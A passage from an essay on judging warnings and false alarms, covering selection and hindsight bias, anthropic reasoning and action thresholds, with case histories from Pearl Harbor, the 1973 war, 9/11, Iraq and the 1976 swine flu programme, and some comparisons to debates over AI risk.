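*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows how a one-sided set of cases can mislead. Scholars of economic growth had studied a few very successful countries, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. Governments in all five had tightly controlled workers and unions, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 for repression, using human rights reports prepared for the US Congress, and compared the scores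 with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries, if anything, grew slightly more slowly. The earlier studies had left out the many countries that repressed labour and stayed poor.

The same check works on the invented warnings. Suppose newspapers got excited about 48 of the 60 false alarms, or 80 percent. If they also got excited about 8 of the 10 real threats, then 8 of the 56 warnings with excited coverage were right. That is 14 percent, the same as for all 70 warnings, so the excitement is no guide. If they got excited about only 2 of the real threats, then 2 of 50 were right, or 4 percent, and the excitement would be a good reason for doubt. A person who has read only about false alarms can't tell which of these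 cases is true.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agreed that researchers should worry about this but had misgivings about Geddes's own tests. They pointed out that choosing cases by their outcome should normally make a real relationship look weaker, but hers looked stronger among the fast growers. They illustrated the usual effect with made-up scores for government performance and local civic life. Across all the governments, each extra point of civic life went with 0.77 extra points of performance. Among only those that scored 120 or more for performance, the figure fell to 0.18. A government with a weak local civic life could get into that group only if something else had raised its score, so within the group civic life hardly seemed to matter.

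Books about the worst overreactions probably mislead in this way. Suppose that thin evidence makes a disastrous overreaction more likely. An overreaction based on good evidence will then get into the book only if something else went very badly wrong, such as a minister panicking. The reader concludes that ministers matter a lot and that the quality of the evidence makes little difference. Collier and Mahoney argue that more detail won't correct this, because studying an unusual case closely doesn't make it typical.

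They also objected to some of the countries that Geddes used. Theda Skocpol had based her theory of revolutions on France, Russia and China, and it gave foreign military threats a large role. Geddes tested that part of the theory on Latin America. She found seven crushing defeats with no revolution within 20 years, and one that fitted the theory, Bolivia's in 1935. But Skocpol had said that her argument didn't apply to countries with a colonial past. Adding cases helps only if the same causes are at work in them.

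Anyone who dislikes a comparison between AI and volcanoes or epidemics can object that the cases are too different, and may be right. They should then say which past cases AI does resemble. If there are none, they can't use history to support their own view either.

One-sided collections are still useful. Geddes thinks they are ideal for learning in detail how something happens and for suggesting causes that others can test. They can also supply the parts of the action threshold other than the probability. The Guadeloupe evacuation gives some idea of the cost of moving 72,000 people out of their homes for months. Armero gives an idea of the loss, and because the mudflows took about two hours to arrive, it also suggests that a working alarm could have prevented a large share of it. These figures will tend to be too high, since people write about the most expensive evacuations and the deadliest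 eruptions.

A single case can also refute a claim that something never happens. The Soviet alert of 1983 showed that an early-warning system can report missiles that aren't there. To learn how often such systems fail, researchers would also have to count the nights when the systems worked correctly.

### Disasters in hindsight

People who collect missed warnings leave out the false alarms. Another problem is that they already know how each case turned out.

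In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment. He gave students in Israel a short account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group what had happened. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome was the true one, so three of the four heard something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the account.

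Students who hadn't heard the result gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory. Those who had heard that the British won gave them 57 percent. Those who had heard that the Gurkhas won gave the Gurkhas 38 percent, compared with 21 percent from students who had heard nothing. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these across several events and groups of students. In every one, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it more likely than those who hadn't heard the result, by an average of about 11 percentage points.

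The students also changed their minds about which facts had been important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after some serious setbacks. Students who believed the British had won found this highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still overestimated how much they would have known.

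Fischhoff allowed that a person who learns of another Gurkha victory might reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances in similar wars. The mistake is to think that the person would have given the higher estimate before learning the outcome.

Other researchers have had mixed results when they repeated his work. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome. It had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The effect may well be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

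With that caution, Fischhoff's figures show how an investigation can go wrong. He calculated that learning of an outcome roughly doubled its odds in the students' minds. Suppose an official receives one of the 70 warnings, correctly gives it a 14 percent chance of being right, and turns down a response costing 2 units because the threshold for that response is 20 percent. The disaster then happens. An investigator who knows this doubles the odds from 1:6 to 1:3, a probability of 25 percent, which is above the threshold, so she concludes that the official was negligent. He did nothing wrong, but she may sincerely believe that she has put herself in his position.

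Hindsight can distort accounts of false alarms too. A reader who knows that La Soufrière did very little in August 1976 will find Tazieff wise and Allègre hysterical, although neither man knew the outcome when they argued.

### Extinction and the survivors' record

Better filing could have prevented some gaps in the historical record. But no record that anyone reads will ever include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived to keep or read it.

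In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) tried to work out how far this misleads people. In their simplest example, a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it. Of 100 planets like Earth, 50 have no eruption, and everyone on them lives. The other 50 have one, and people survive on only 5. That leaves 55 planets with people on them, 5 of which have an eruption in their past. Survivors who go by the record will put the chance of an eruption at 5 in 55, or about 9 percent, when it was really 50 percent, so their estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the factor. If an event would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and his co-authors think that estimates of its probability based on history deserve no confidence.

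They were mainly concerned with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they also criticized part of the case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists had argued that the Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of cosmic rays with higher energies than the collider could reach. They objected that nobody could have observed any other outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, avoided this problem by using the ages of planets and Earth's relatively late formation. They concluded that natural catastrophes that leave no observers happen at most about once in a billion years.

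*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the correction is a mistake. Thomas accepts that among planets where life survives, the true rate of deadly events will tend to be higher than the recorded rate. But survival is also evidence of living somewhere fairly safe, which lowers the estimate. According to Thomas, the two effects cancel out, so the historical rate is a reasonable guide. What a person ought to believe depends on the evidence she has, whether or not she could have been alive to collect evidence of the opposite.

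A commenter called Trammell gave an example in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about the paper. Someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction from a supervolcano is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten. People survive the first year in five of every ten possible worlds with the higher risk, and in nine of every ten with the lower risk. So if she is alive after a year, she should lower her probability that she faces the higher risk from 50 percent to 5 in 14, or about 36 percent. Her survival is evidence about the risk, just as a year without rain is evidence about the climate.

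Lukas Finnveden replied that the answer changes if there are other inhabited planets and one follows a particular rule for reasoning about which observer one is likely to be. Under that rule, the answer rises to 38.5 percent with two planets. He considers the rule unreasonable and doubts that the effect is ever large.

Thomas seems to be right, at least in cases as simple as these. If he is, Mueller's list of apocalypses that never came is some evidence that the threats were harmless. Civilization has a 59 percent chance of surviving five threats that each have a one-in-ten chance of ending it, and is certain to survive five harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio in favour of harmless is 1 divided by 0.59, or about 1.7. A reader who began 50 percent confident that the threats were harmless should move to 63 percent.

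Records are also much better for some dangers than for others. Geologists can date, measure and count craters. Thomas notes that there is little evidence about novel kinds of catastrophe, and this applies to AI whoever is right about the survivors.

### If the loss is large enough

Many people distrust action thresholds because they become tiny when the possible loss is enormous. The drastic step in the example costs 4 units and prevents half of a loss of 20, so its threshold is 40 percent. If the loss were 20,000, the threshold would be 0.04 percent, and if it were 20 million, the threshold would be 4 in 10 million. Anybody who wants a drastic response can apparently justify it by imagining a bigger catastrophe, regardless of how many past warnings were right.

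Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for someone's wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. However little the victim believes him, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Extinction lends itself to this reasoning because one can count as losses all the people who might have been born later, as well as the eight billion alive now.

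One reply is that drastic responses can cause catastrophes too. Suppose that the drastic step has a 1 percent chance of bringing about a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent. Making the loss bigger then makes the response more dangerous as well as more valuable. The threshold becomes

cost ÷ (loss × share prevented) + chance of causing the loss ÷ share prevented

The first term shrinks towards zero as the loss from the imagined catastrophe grows, but the second stays at 2 percent (1 percent divided by one half). Amodei makes an argument of this type when he objects that a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Supporters of a halt can answer, perhaps rightly, that his risk is as speculative as theirs. The two sides would then at least be arguing about how likely each risk is instead of competing to imagine the greatest loss.

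It's also doubtful that anyone can estimate a probability as small as 4 in 10 million for something new, because the chance that the expert has made a mistake is much larger. A record of 70 warnings is too short to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. With a threshold that low, nobody could ever show that a threat was too unlikely to act on. Governments would have to take drastic steps against particle colliders, supervolcanoes, AI and any other threat people thought of, and they don't have the resources to do all of that.

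Officials can investigate most of the threats they are warned about. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the remote chance of a collider destroying the Earth "deserves close scrutiny", which is a much weaker demand than switching the machine off. In the example, officials who could find out in time which ten threats were real would take the drastic step only ten times, spending 40 units to save 100. They could then spend up to 60 units on inquiries without a net loss. But inquiries don't always give an answer in time. The scientists at Nevado del Ruiz understood the danger well and still couldn't say when the volcano would erupt.

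The objection from large stakes has less force against people who think the danger is likely. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction from AI above 10 percent, which is alarming even without counting future generations. Suppose a response would halve the danger, create no comparable danger of its own, and do as much harm as eight million deaths. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the response is justified when the chance of extinction is above 0.2 percent, which is eight million divided by four billion. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million should reject it despite the stakes, and someone who agrees with Hubinger should accept it, so they disagree about the probability.

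## Intelligence warnings: Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war, September 11 and Iraq

Military and intelligence officials often have to decide whether to act on an uncertain warning, and historians can reconstruct some of those decisions in detail. The United States failed to anticipate Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and al-Qaeda's attacks in 2001, and Israel was slow to prepare for the war of October 1973. In 2002 American and British analysts made the opposite mistake, warning of Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Each government had been through an earlier alarm or surprise, and people have blamed that experience for what its officials did next.

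### Pearl Harbor, 1941

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on the morning of 7 December 1941 and killed about 2,400 Americans. Codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials in Washington knew that war was close. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter tried to explain why they still did not see the attack coming. She distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the far more numerous clues that pointed elsewhere. Some intelligence suggested that Japan might strike Pearl Harbor, but according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. The signals are easy to pick out in hindsight, but in November 1941 they looked much like the noise.

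On 27 November 1941, with talks between the United States and Japan stalled, the Navy Department sent what it called a war warning to Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet. It told him to expect an aggressive move by Japan within days, and listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the probable targets, but not Hawaii. The Army separately warned General Walter Short, whose soldiers were supposed to protect the fleet in harbour, that fighting might start at any moment. It also told him to let Japan commit the first overt act and not to alarm civilians.

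Short chose the lowest of three alert levels, which covered only sabotage. More than a third of Hawaii's people were of Japanese descent, and he feared that some of them would attack his airfields. His men parked the aircraft close together in the open, where a few guards could watch them, and kept most of the anti-aircraft ammunition in storage. Short reported to Washington that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody there objected. No saboteurs came, but the Japanese pilots found the aircraft in rows and destroyed or damaged more than 300 across the Army and Navy.

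Short acted promptly on the warning, but he prepared for a threat that was not real, and this left him more exposed to the real one. The usual calculation of an action threshold assumes that officials know which threat they are responding to.

Earlier alarms may have made the commanders less alert. Wohlstetter examined three, which began in June 1940, July 1941 and October 1941. (A review in a CIA journal puts all three in 1941, but the first was a year earlier.) According to History News Network, she believed that earlier signs of an attack had lowered America's guard, as false alarms do. The evidence for this is patchy. The 1940 alert was much more demanding than the other two, with soldiers in Hawaii manning their guns for weeks in case of a raid from across the Pacific, but Short did not take command until February 1941.

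A clearer example comes from the morning of the attack. At about 6.45 an American destroyer sank a small submarine just outside the harbour. Kimmel later testified that he had waited for confirmation because there had been false reports of submarines before. But the news reached him only about a quarter of an hour before the bombs fell, so believing it at once would have gained him very little. Just after seven, two radar operators reported a large formation of aircraft. The lieutenant who took the call told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers from California, a reason that didn't depend on earlier false alarms.

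*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* uses Pearl Harbor to illustrate a mathematical model of an analyst's choice between sounding the alarm now and waiting to learn more. The right choice depends partly on how long a response takes to prepare. Dispersing aircraft and issuing ammunition takes hours, and the unmistakable evidence arrived within about an hour of the attack, so waiting for it would have left General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, too little time to prepare.

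In 1947 Congress created the CIA, partly so that one agency would see all the signals together. The reviewer in the CIA's journal was confident that postwar reforms had "substantially eliminated" many of the weaknesses Wohlstetter described.

### An alert in May and a war in October

If remembering an expensive false alarm ever makes a government slow to act, it should have done so in Israel in 1973.

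In the spring of 1973, reports reached Israel that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Eli Zeira, the new head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for it anyway in an operation called Blue-White. The army hurried to form new units and moved stores closer to the fronts, but did not call up reservists in large numbers. No attack came in May, and the alert ended in August.

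Published figures for the cost run from about $10 million to several times that. Even $40 million would have been less than half of one percent of Israel's annual economic output. The lower figure appears in a famous story from the memoirs of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. He quoted Dayan as saying that he hadn't mobilised in October because Sadat had already made him do it twice, at $10 million a time, and he thought Sadat wasn't serious the third time. The story is less convincing as evidence for the cry-wolf effect because it comes from Sadat, who claimed credit for the deception. The explanation also suited Dayan, since falling for a clever deception is less embarrassing than misjudging an enemy.

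In his memoirs, Sadat presented the May threat as a deception, but he is also reported to have said that he planned a real attack and postponed it because of an American-Soviet summit. Syria, his ally, also needed more time. Neither reason has much to do with Israel's preparations, so there is little to suggest that Blue-White deterred him. Most likely the warning was right about what Egypt intended and wrong about the date, though an official who remembered only the quiet summer would have considered it a false alarm. Egypt and Syria attacked less than five months later, and some of the units and stores that the Israeli army used in October were ready because of Blue-White.

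On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel to see the prime minister, Golda Meir. He had met Israeli officials in May and August without sounding an alarm, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, so he was not in the habit of raising false alarms. This time he told Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack and that he expected Egypt to join them. By 5 October the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of both countries. Israeli military intelligence circulated a long list of signs that Egypt and Syria had finished preparing, and five of its six senior analysts on the two countries thought war certain or highly likely. Its official assessments still rated the probability of war as low, and the generals and ministers who read them did not know that most of these analysts disagreed.

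Elazar put the regular army on high alert that day and reinforced the front line. Early the next morning, after an Egyptian source told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that war would start within hours, Elazar asked to mobilise the reserves in full. Dayan wanted a smaller call-up. Meir approved a large one around nine o'clock, and the attack began at two in the afternoon. Israel recovered and drove the invaders back, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died.

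Zeira's mistake is hard to blame on Blue-White, because he already held the theory that led to it before that spring alert. He believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. He applied this theory, later known as the Concept, again in October. But the quiet summer improved his reputation. He had been right when Dayan and Elazar were wrong, so people had more reason to believe him the next time.

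Elazar raised the alert on 5 October and asked for full mobilisation on the 6th, although he had pressed for Blue-White and might have been expected to be the most reluctant to repeat it. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits him with a clear approach to managing risk.

Dayan fits the cry-wolf explanation best, because he prepared for war in the spring and held back in the autumn. But he also worried that the world, and above all the United States, would blame Israel for the war if it mobilised first, and he could have had that worry without an earlier false alarm.

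Egypt and Syria deliberately encouraged the mistake. After the war, an Israeli army investigation found that both governments knew how much importance Israel attached to deterrence and fed it false reports of their own fear, according to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020). Israeli leaders also had an earlier intelligence failure to remember. Before the 1948 war, analysts had dismissed the idea of an all-out Arab invasion, and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's founding prime minister, had sensibly ignored them. Israel Galili, a minister who had been a senior commander at that time, raised no alarm either when he discussed the danger with Meir and the generals in 1973, although, according to the article, he must have remembered this episode.

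Blue-White probably contributed to the hesitation, mainly by making Zeira more credible. But Israeli officials had so many other reasons to hesitate that they might well have hesitated without it.

They also asked the wrong question about mobilising. By common estimates the war cost Israel about as much as its economy produced in a year. Suppose a full call-up would have cost 1 percent of a year's output, more than twice even the higher estimates for Blue-White, and would have prevented a tenth of the loss. It was then worth ordering at any probability above 10 percent, before counting the lives it might save. Zeira's "low" could have meant 5 percent or 20, and nobody needed to think war likely in order to mobilise. (This leaves out Dayan's worry about the blame, and the chance that mobilising would itself start a war.)

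A commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, blamed the Concept and recommended dismissing Zeira and Elazar. Military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own conclusions. At least one general later misapplied the lesson. When Sadat offered in November 1977 to come to Jerusalem to talk about peace, Mordechai Gur, Elazar's successor as chief of staff, publicly warned that Sadat might be planning another deception like the one in 1973. Sadat came, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

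### September 11 and the millennium alert

In December 1999 Jordanian police broke up a cell planning to bomb sites popular with American and Israeli tourists. Two weeks later an American customs officer stopped Ahmed Ressam arriving from Canada with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. The 9/11 Commission found that information about terrorism moved unusually freely through the government in those weeks, even out of the FBI, which normally shared very little, partly because everyone was already on edge about the Y2K computer fault. If so, worry about Y2K, which many people now dismiss as a false alarm, helped officials deal with a real plot. The government relaxed once the new year had passed.

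The warnings grew more urgent during 2001. In May the head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre rated the threat 7 out of 10, compared with 8 during the millennium alert, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*. In June and July, reports warned of "spectacular" attacks with many casualties, and one said that something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen.

Officials acted on these warnings, which Tristan Harris has compared with recent evidence about AI. The military raised its protection for troops in six countries to the highest level and moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain. The embassy in Yemen closed. The CIA worked with about 20 countries to disrupt al-Qaeda cells, and may have prevented attacks on two or three American embassies. Officials had particularly feared an attack on 4 July. When the day passed without one, they kept the alert going,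 the opposite of what the cry-wolf effect would predict.

Officials did much less at home. On 5 July Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, had the CIA brief the agencies responsible for borders, aviation and immigration. People who attended remember being told not to pass the information on. The immigration official asked for a summary to send to her field offices but never got one. The aviation regulator gave airlines a presentation that mentioned suicide hijackings, but assured them there was no sign of any group "thinking in that direction".

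On 6 August 2001 the president's daily intelligence briefing included an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year about bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the United States. President George W. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he regarded the article as historical, and most of it was. It described threats from 1997 and 1998 and noted that analysts could not corroborate the more sensational ones. But it also reported that the FBI had noticed suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings and was running about 70 investigations related to bin Laden. None of Bush's senior security officials called a meeting about it.

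A few hints suggest that officials had grown tired or suspicious of warnings. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was just studying American reactions. Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director, claimed that Attorney General John Ashcroft had told him he didn't want to hear about the threats anymore, which Ashcroft denied. The commissioners put more weight on a gap between agencies. Agencies working abroad were watching for attacks abroad, and domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorists already living in the United States, so nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it. The domestic agencies also had no plans for responding to a threat, whereas the overseas agencies had plans they had practised.

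The 9/11 Commission also called the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks a failure of imagination. Its *Foresight — and Hindsight* recounts a 1998 report of a plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city, but few officials thought through what defending against such an attack would require. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, is wary of this kind of criticism. In hindsight, a few Arab students at flying schools who had no obvious prospect of a flying job seem to call for immediate investigation. He argues that if the terrorists had used chemical trucks, everyone would now be lamenting the missed reports about Arabs at truck-driving schools, and he is sure that such reports exist.

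His objection doesn't apply to officials' best lead, which required hardly any imagination. In early 2000 the CIA watched Khalid al Mihdhar meet other suspected terrorists in Malaysia, and it knew that he had an American visa. On 22 August 2001 two FBI analysts learned that he had entered the United States on 4 July. One of them asked the New York office to find him, but her request didn't go out until 28 August, and she had marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. He helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon on 11 September, 14 days after the request went out.

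### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded the following March. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, reported that investigators then found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. About all the agencies had got right was that Iraq's missiles could fly further than the United Nations allowed. According to the Arms Control Association, the commissioners told the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost every judgment.

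The same agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors discovered afterwards that the programmes were much more advanced than analysts had thought, and that Iraq had hidden them well. Jervis argues that the analysts "overlearned" this lesson and, determined not to miss a hidden programme again, read too much into what they saw.

Britain's Butler Review, formally the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), similarly found "a tendency for assessments to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors" (reproduced by Global Policy Forum). Laurence Silberman, who co-chaired the American commission, also blamed old assumptions from the Gulf War and a shortage of new information, according to RFE/RL.

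Jervis shows how analysts applied the lesson when they saw less activity than a full weapons programme would produce. They attributed the difference to concealment. One CIA memo cited years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the biological weapons units were well hidden. If analysts expect to find nothing whether the weapons exist or not, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't change their minds. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of the Iraqi dictator Saddam Hussein, had told interviewers after he defected in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material, but he had little influence on the estimate.

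A more recent lesson was similarly harmful. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, later the defence secretary, criticized the intelligence agencies for assuming that hostile countries could not adapt equipment bought for other purposes. Soon afterwards Iraq began buying aluminium tubes for artillery rockets, and the CIA mistakenly concluded that they were for enriching uranium.

The shock of 1991 may not explain the whole error. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the agencies' published assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002. Early that year, the agencies still thought that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's weapons, and they had no direct evidence that any remained. If analysts had learned the error in 1991, it should have appeared sooner. Jervis replies that much of the change followed new information. Detailed but false reports of mobile biological laboratories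 began to arrive in 2000, many of them from a defector code-named Curveball, and the argument over the tubes began in the spring of 2001. The lesson of 1991 could explain why analysts believed such reports so readily, but not their timing.

Jervis largely rejects the popular explanation that political pressure caused the error over Iraq. Every intelligence service he knows of believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, including those of countries that opposed the war. The American agencies also resisted heavy pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. Their resistance also counts against a simple theory of overlearning, in which analysts who had just missed September 11 would be expected to exaggerate the next terrorist connection.

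Jervis makes an exception for the last few months. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found nothing at a site that was supposed to be a key biological weapons facility, yet the agencies did not reconsider. He suspects that analysts knew by then that the war would happen anyway. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, is more critical of the administration and notes that the White House was already promoting the war to the public before the agencies wrote their estimate.

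The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the evidence did not support the estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005). Richard Betts, a political scientist who has studied surprise attacks for decades, disagrees. He calls it "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available" (quoted in The American Interest, 2007) and blames the failure mainly on how little information the agencies had collected. Jervis takes a middle position. He thinks better analysis would have produced a less confident estimate with the same conclusion, and that Bush would probably have gone to war regardless. If he's right, the false alarm helped to justify the invasion but didn't cause it.

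People still remembered the intelligence failure over Iraq in February 2022, when the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. He acknowledged that some people doubted him because earlier American intelligence had proved wrong. Russia invaded a week later. Memory of past errors was only one reason for doubt, as it had been in 1973. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence services had expected Russia to hold back because of the harm it would suffer in conquering Ukraine.

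### Whether agencies can avoid both mistakes

Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence about an enemy's plans is nearly always ambiguous and each remedy has a side effect. An agency that warns more readily will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and its readers will eventually stop listening. If it appoints someone to argue against every consensus, readers will learn to treat the objections as a formality. *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (Betts, 2007) compares September 11, when the agencies missed a threat, with Iraq, when they imagined one. E-International Relations likens the cycle of failures, reforms and new weaknesses to whack-a-mole.

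Erik Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, is more hopeful. Most writers on the subject study only failures, so he compared failures with attacks that governments stopped. Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American codebreakers worked out where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike, and Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and laid an ambush. Dahl concludes that success depends more on precise warning of a particular attack, and on decision makers willing to act on it, than on imagination or clever analysis. His theory fits September 11 quite well. The United States quickly closed its embassy in Yemen after a specific threat, but did very little in response to vague threats at home.

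The two views can be reconciled. Take the invented record of 70 warnings, 10 of them right. Suppose that officials act on the 20 that seem most serious and catch 6 of the 10 real threats, with 14 needless responses. After a disaster they lower their standard and act on 40. They then catch 9 real threats, but needless responses rise to 31, as Betts would expect. If better sources had instead put 9 of the real threats among the top 20, officials would have caught all 9 with only 11 needless responses. Reforms that just make people readier to sound the alarm reduce missed threats but increase needless responses. Better information can reduce both, although an agency can't get it just by deciding to.

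Dahl's two conditions can also be met when a warning is false, as happened with Iraq. Curveball described particular laboratories in convincing detail, and American leaders were more than willing to act on what he said. Dahl's comparison could not have revealed this weakness, because in all of his cases somebody really was planning an attack.

### Which warnings get an inquiry

The United States held four official investigations in the few years after Pearl Harbor, but nobody held a public inquiry into the alerts that preceded the attack, or into Blue-White. White House staff reviewed the millennium alert, but only internally. The Israeli army paper *Early Warning Revisited* notes that scholars also concentrated for several decades on attacks that governments failed to detect. The 9/11 commissioners drew parallels from Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, according to the Los Angeles Times'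 *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

This ought to make institutions too quick to sound the alarm. A commission that investigates how officials missed an attack will recommend that they share more information, imagine more possibilities and warn sooner, and it has no reason to work out how many extra false alarms would follow. The Financial Times' *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) says intelligence agencies are under permanent pressure never to miss a disaster, and suggests that this contributed to the error over Iraq. Gur's suspicion of Sadat fits the same pattern. The people whose job is to warn governments, at least, seem to learn mainly from missed disasters, contrary to the fear that governments learn mainly from overreactions.

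Iraq is an exception, since the United States, Britain and Australia all investigated a false alarm, but that alarm had helped to justify a war. Inquiries seem to follow great losses, whether a missed warning or a false alarm came before them.

These histories cannot show how many similar warnings were false. Jervis says that nobody can yet estimate how often intelligence fails, because it would be hard to count either the failures or the total number of cases. Some of the necessary records are secret, but opening the archives would not be enough. Between January and September 2001, the president's daily briefings contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden. To judge which of their warnings were true, a historian would have to decide whether the embassy plots that the CIA may have disrupted were real. Even the 9/11 commissioners, who had access to the classified reports, could not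 say for certain whether the summer's warnings had anything to do with the attacks of September 11.

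## Epidemic warnings: swine flu, the 2009 pandemic and COVID-19

Public health officials publish far more of their reasoning than intelligence agencies do, so it is easier to follow what they learned from one warning to the next. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never arrived. The 2009 pandemic killed far fewer people than some governments had planned for. Many governments reacted late to COVID-19 in early 2020. If false alarms make officials ignore the next warning, the records of these three cases should contain evidence of it.

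### Fort Dix, 1976

In January 1976 flu broke out at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army camp of about 19,000 people (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, 2006). One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary strain, but the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in the dead man and a few others. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it from one another.

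*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, reconstructs what happened next. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it. There had been pandemics in 1957 and 1968, and according to one popular theory they came every 11 years, so the next seemed nearly due. But weeks of searching had found no other human cases anywhere in the world except in people who had been near pigs.

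CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most later recalled having privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. Officials then told President Gerald Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg report in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, that CDC's director, David Sencer, was proud of having refused to give odds. Doctors of his generation thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a guess.

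Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, explained the group's logic with a table of four cases, depending on whether there was a pandemic and whether people were vaccinated. He thought avoidable harm to public health occurred in only one case, a pandemic without vaccination. Someone who reasons this way sees no harm in a false alarm, and so will act on almost any probability of a pandemic above zero.

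Sencer had a real deadline. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If farmers then slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, production could not restart for several months. Sencer and Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, defended the decision 30 years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). CDC, they recall, had argued in its memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

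Because of the roosters, the government had to decide in March whether to make the vaccine, but it could have decided later whether to inject it into 200 million people. Sencer put both decisions into one proposal, with two weeks to answer, and Ford announced before the end of the month that the government would vaccinate every American. Another adviser, Russell Alexander, had suggested pausing for more evidence between the two steps, but so mildly that some of his colleagues barely remembered it.

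### How the programme ended

Vaccination did not begin until 1 October. Insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and Congress agreed to take on the liability only after a mysterious illness killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia. For four days in August swine flu was a suspect. (It turned out to be Legionnaires' disease.)

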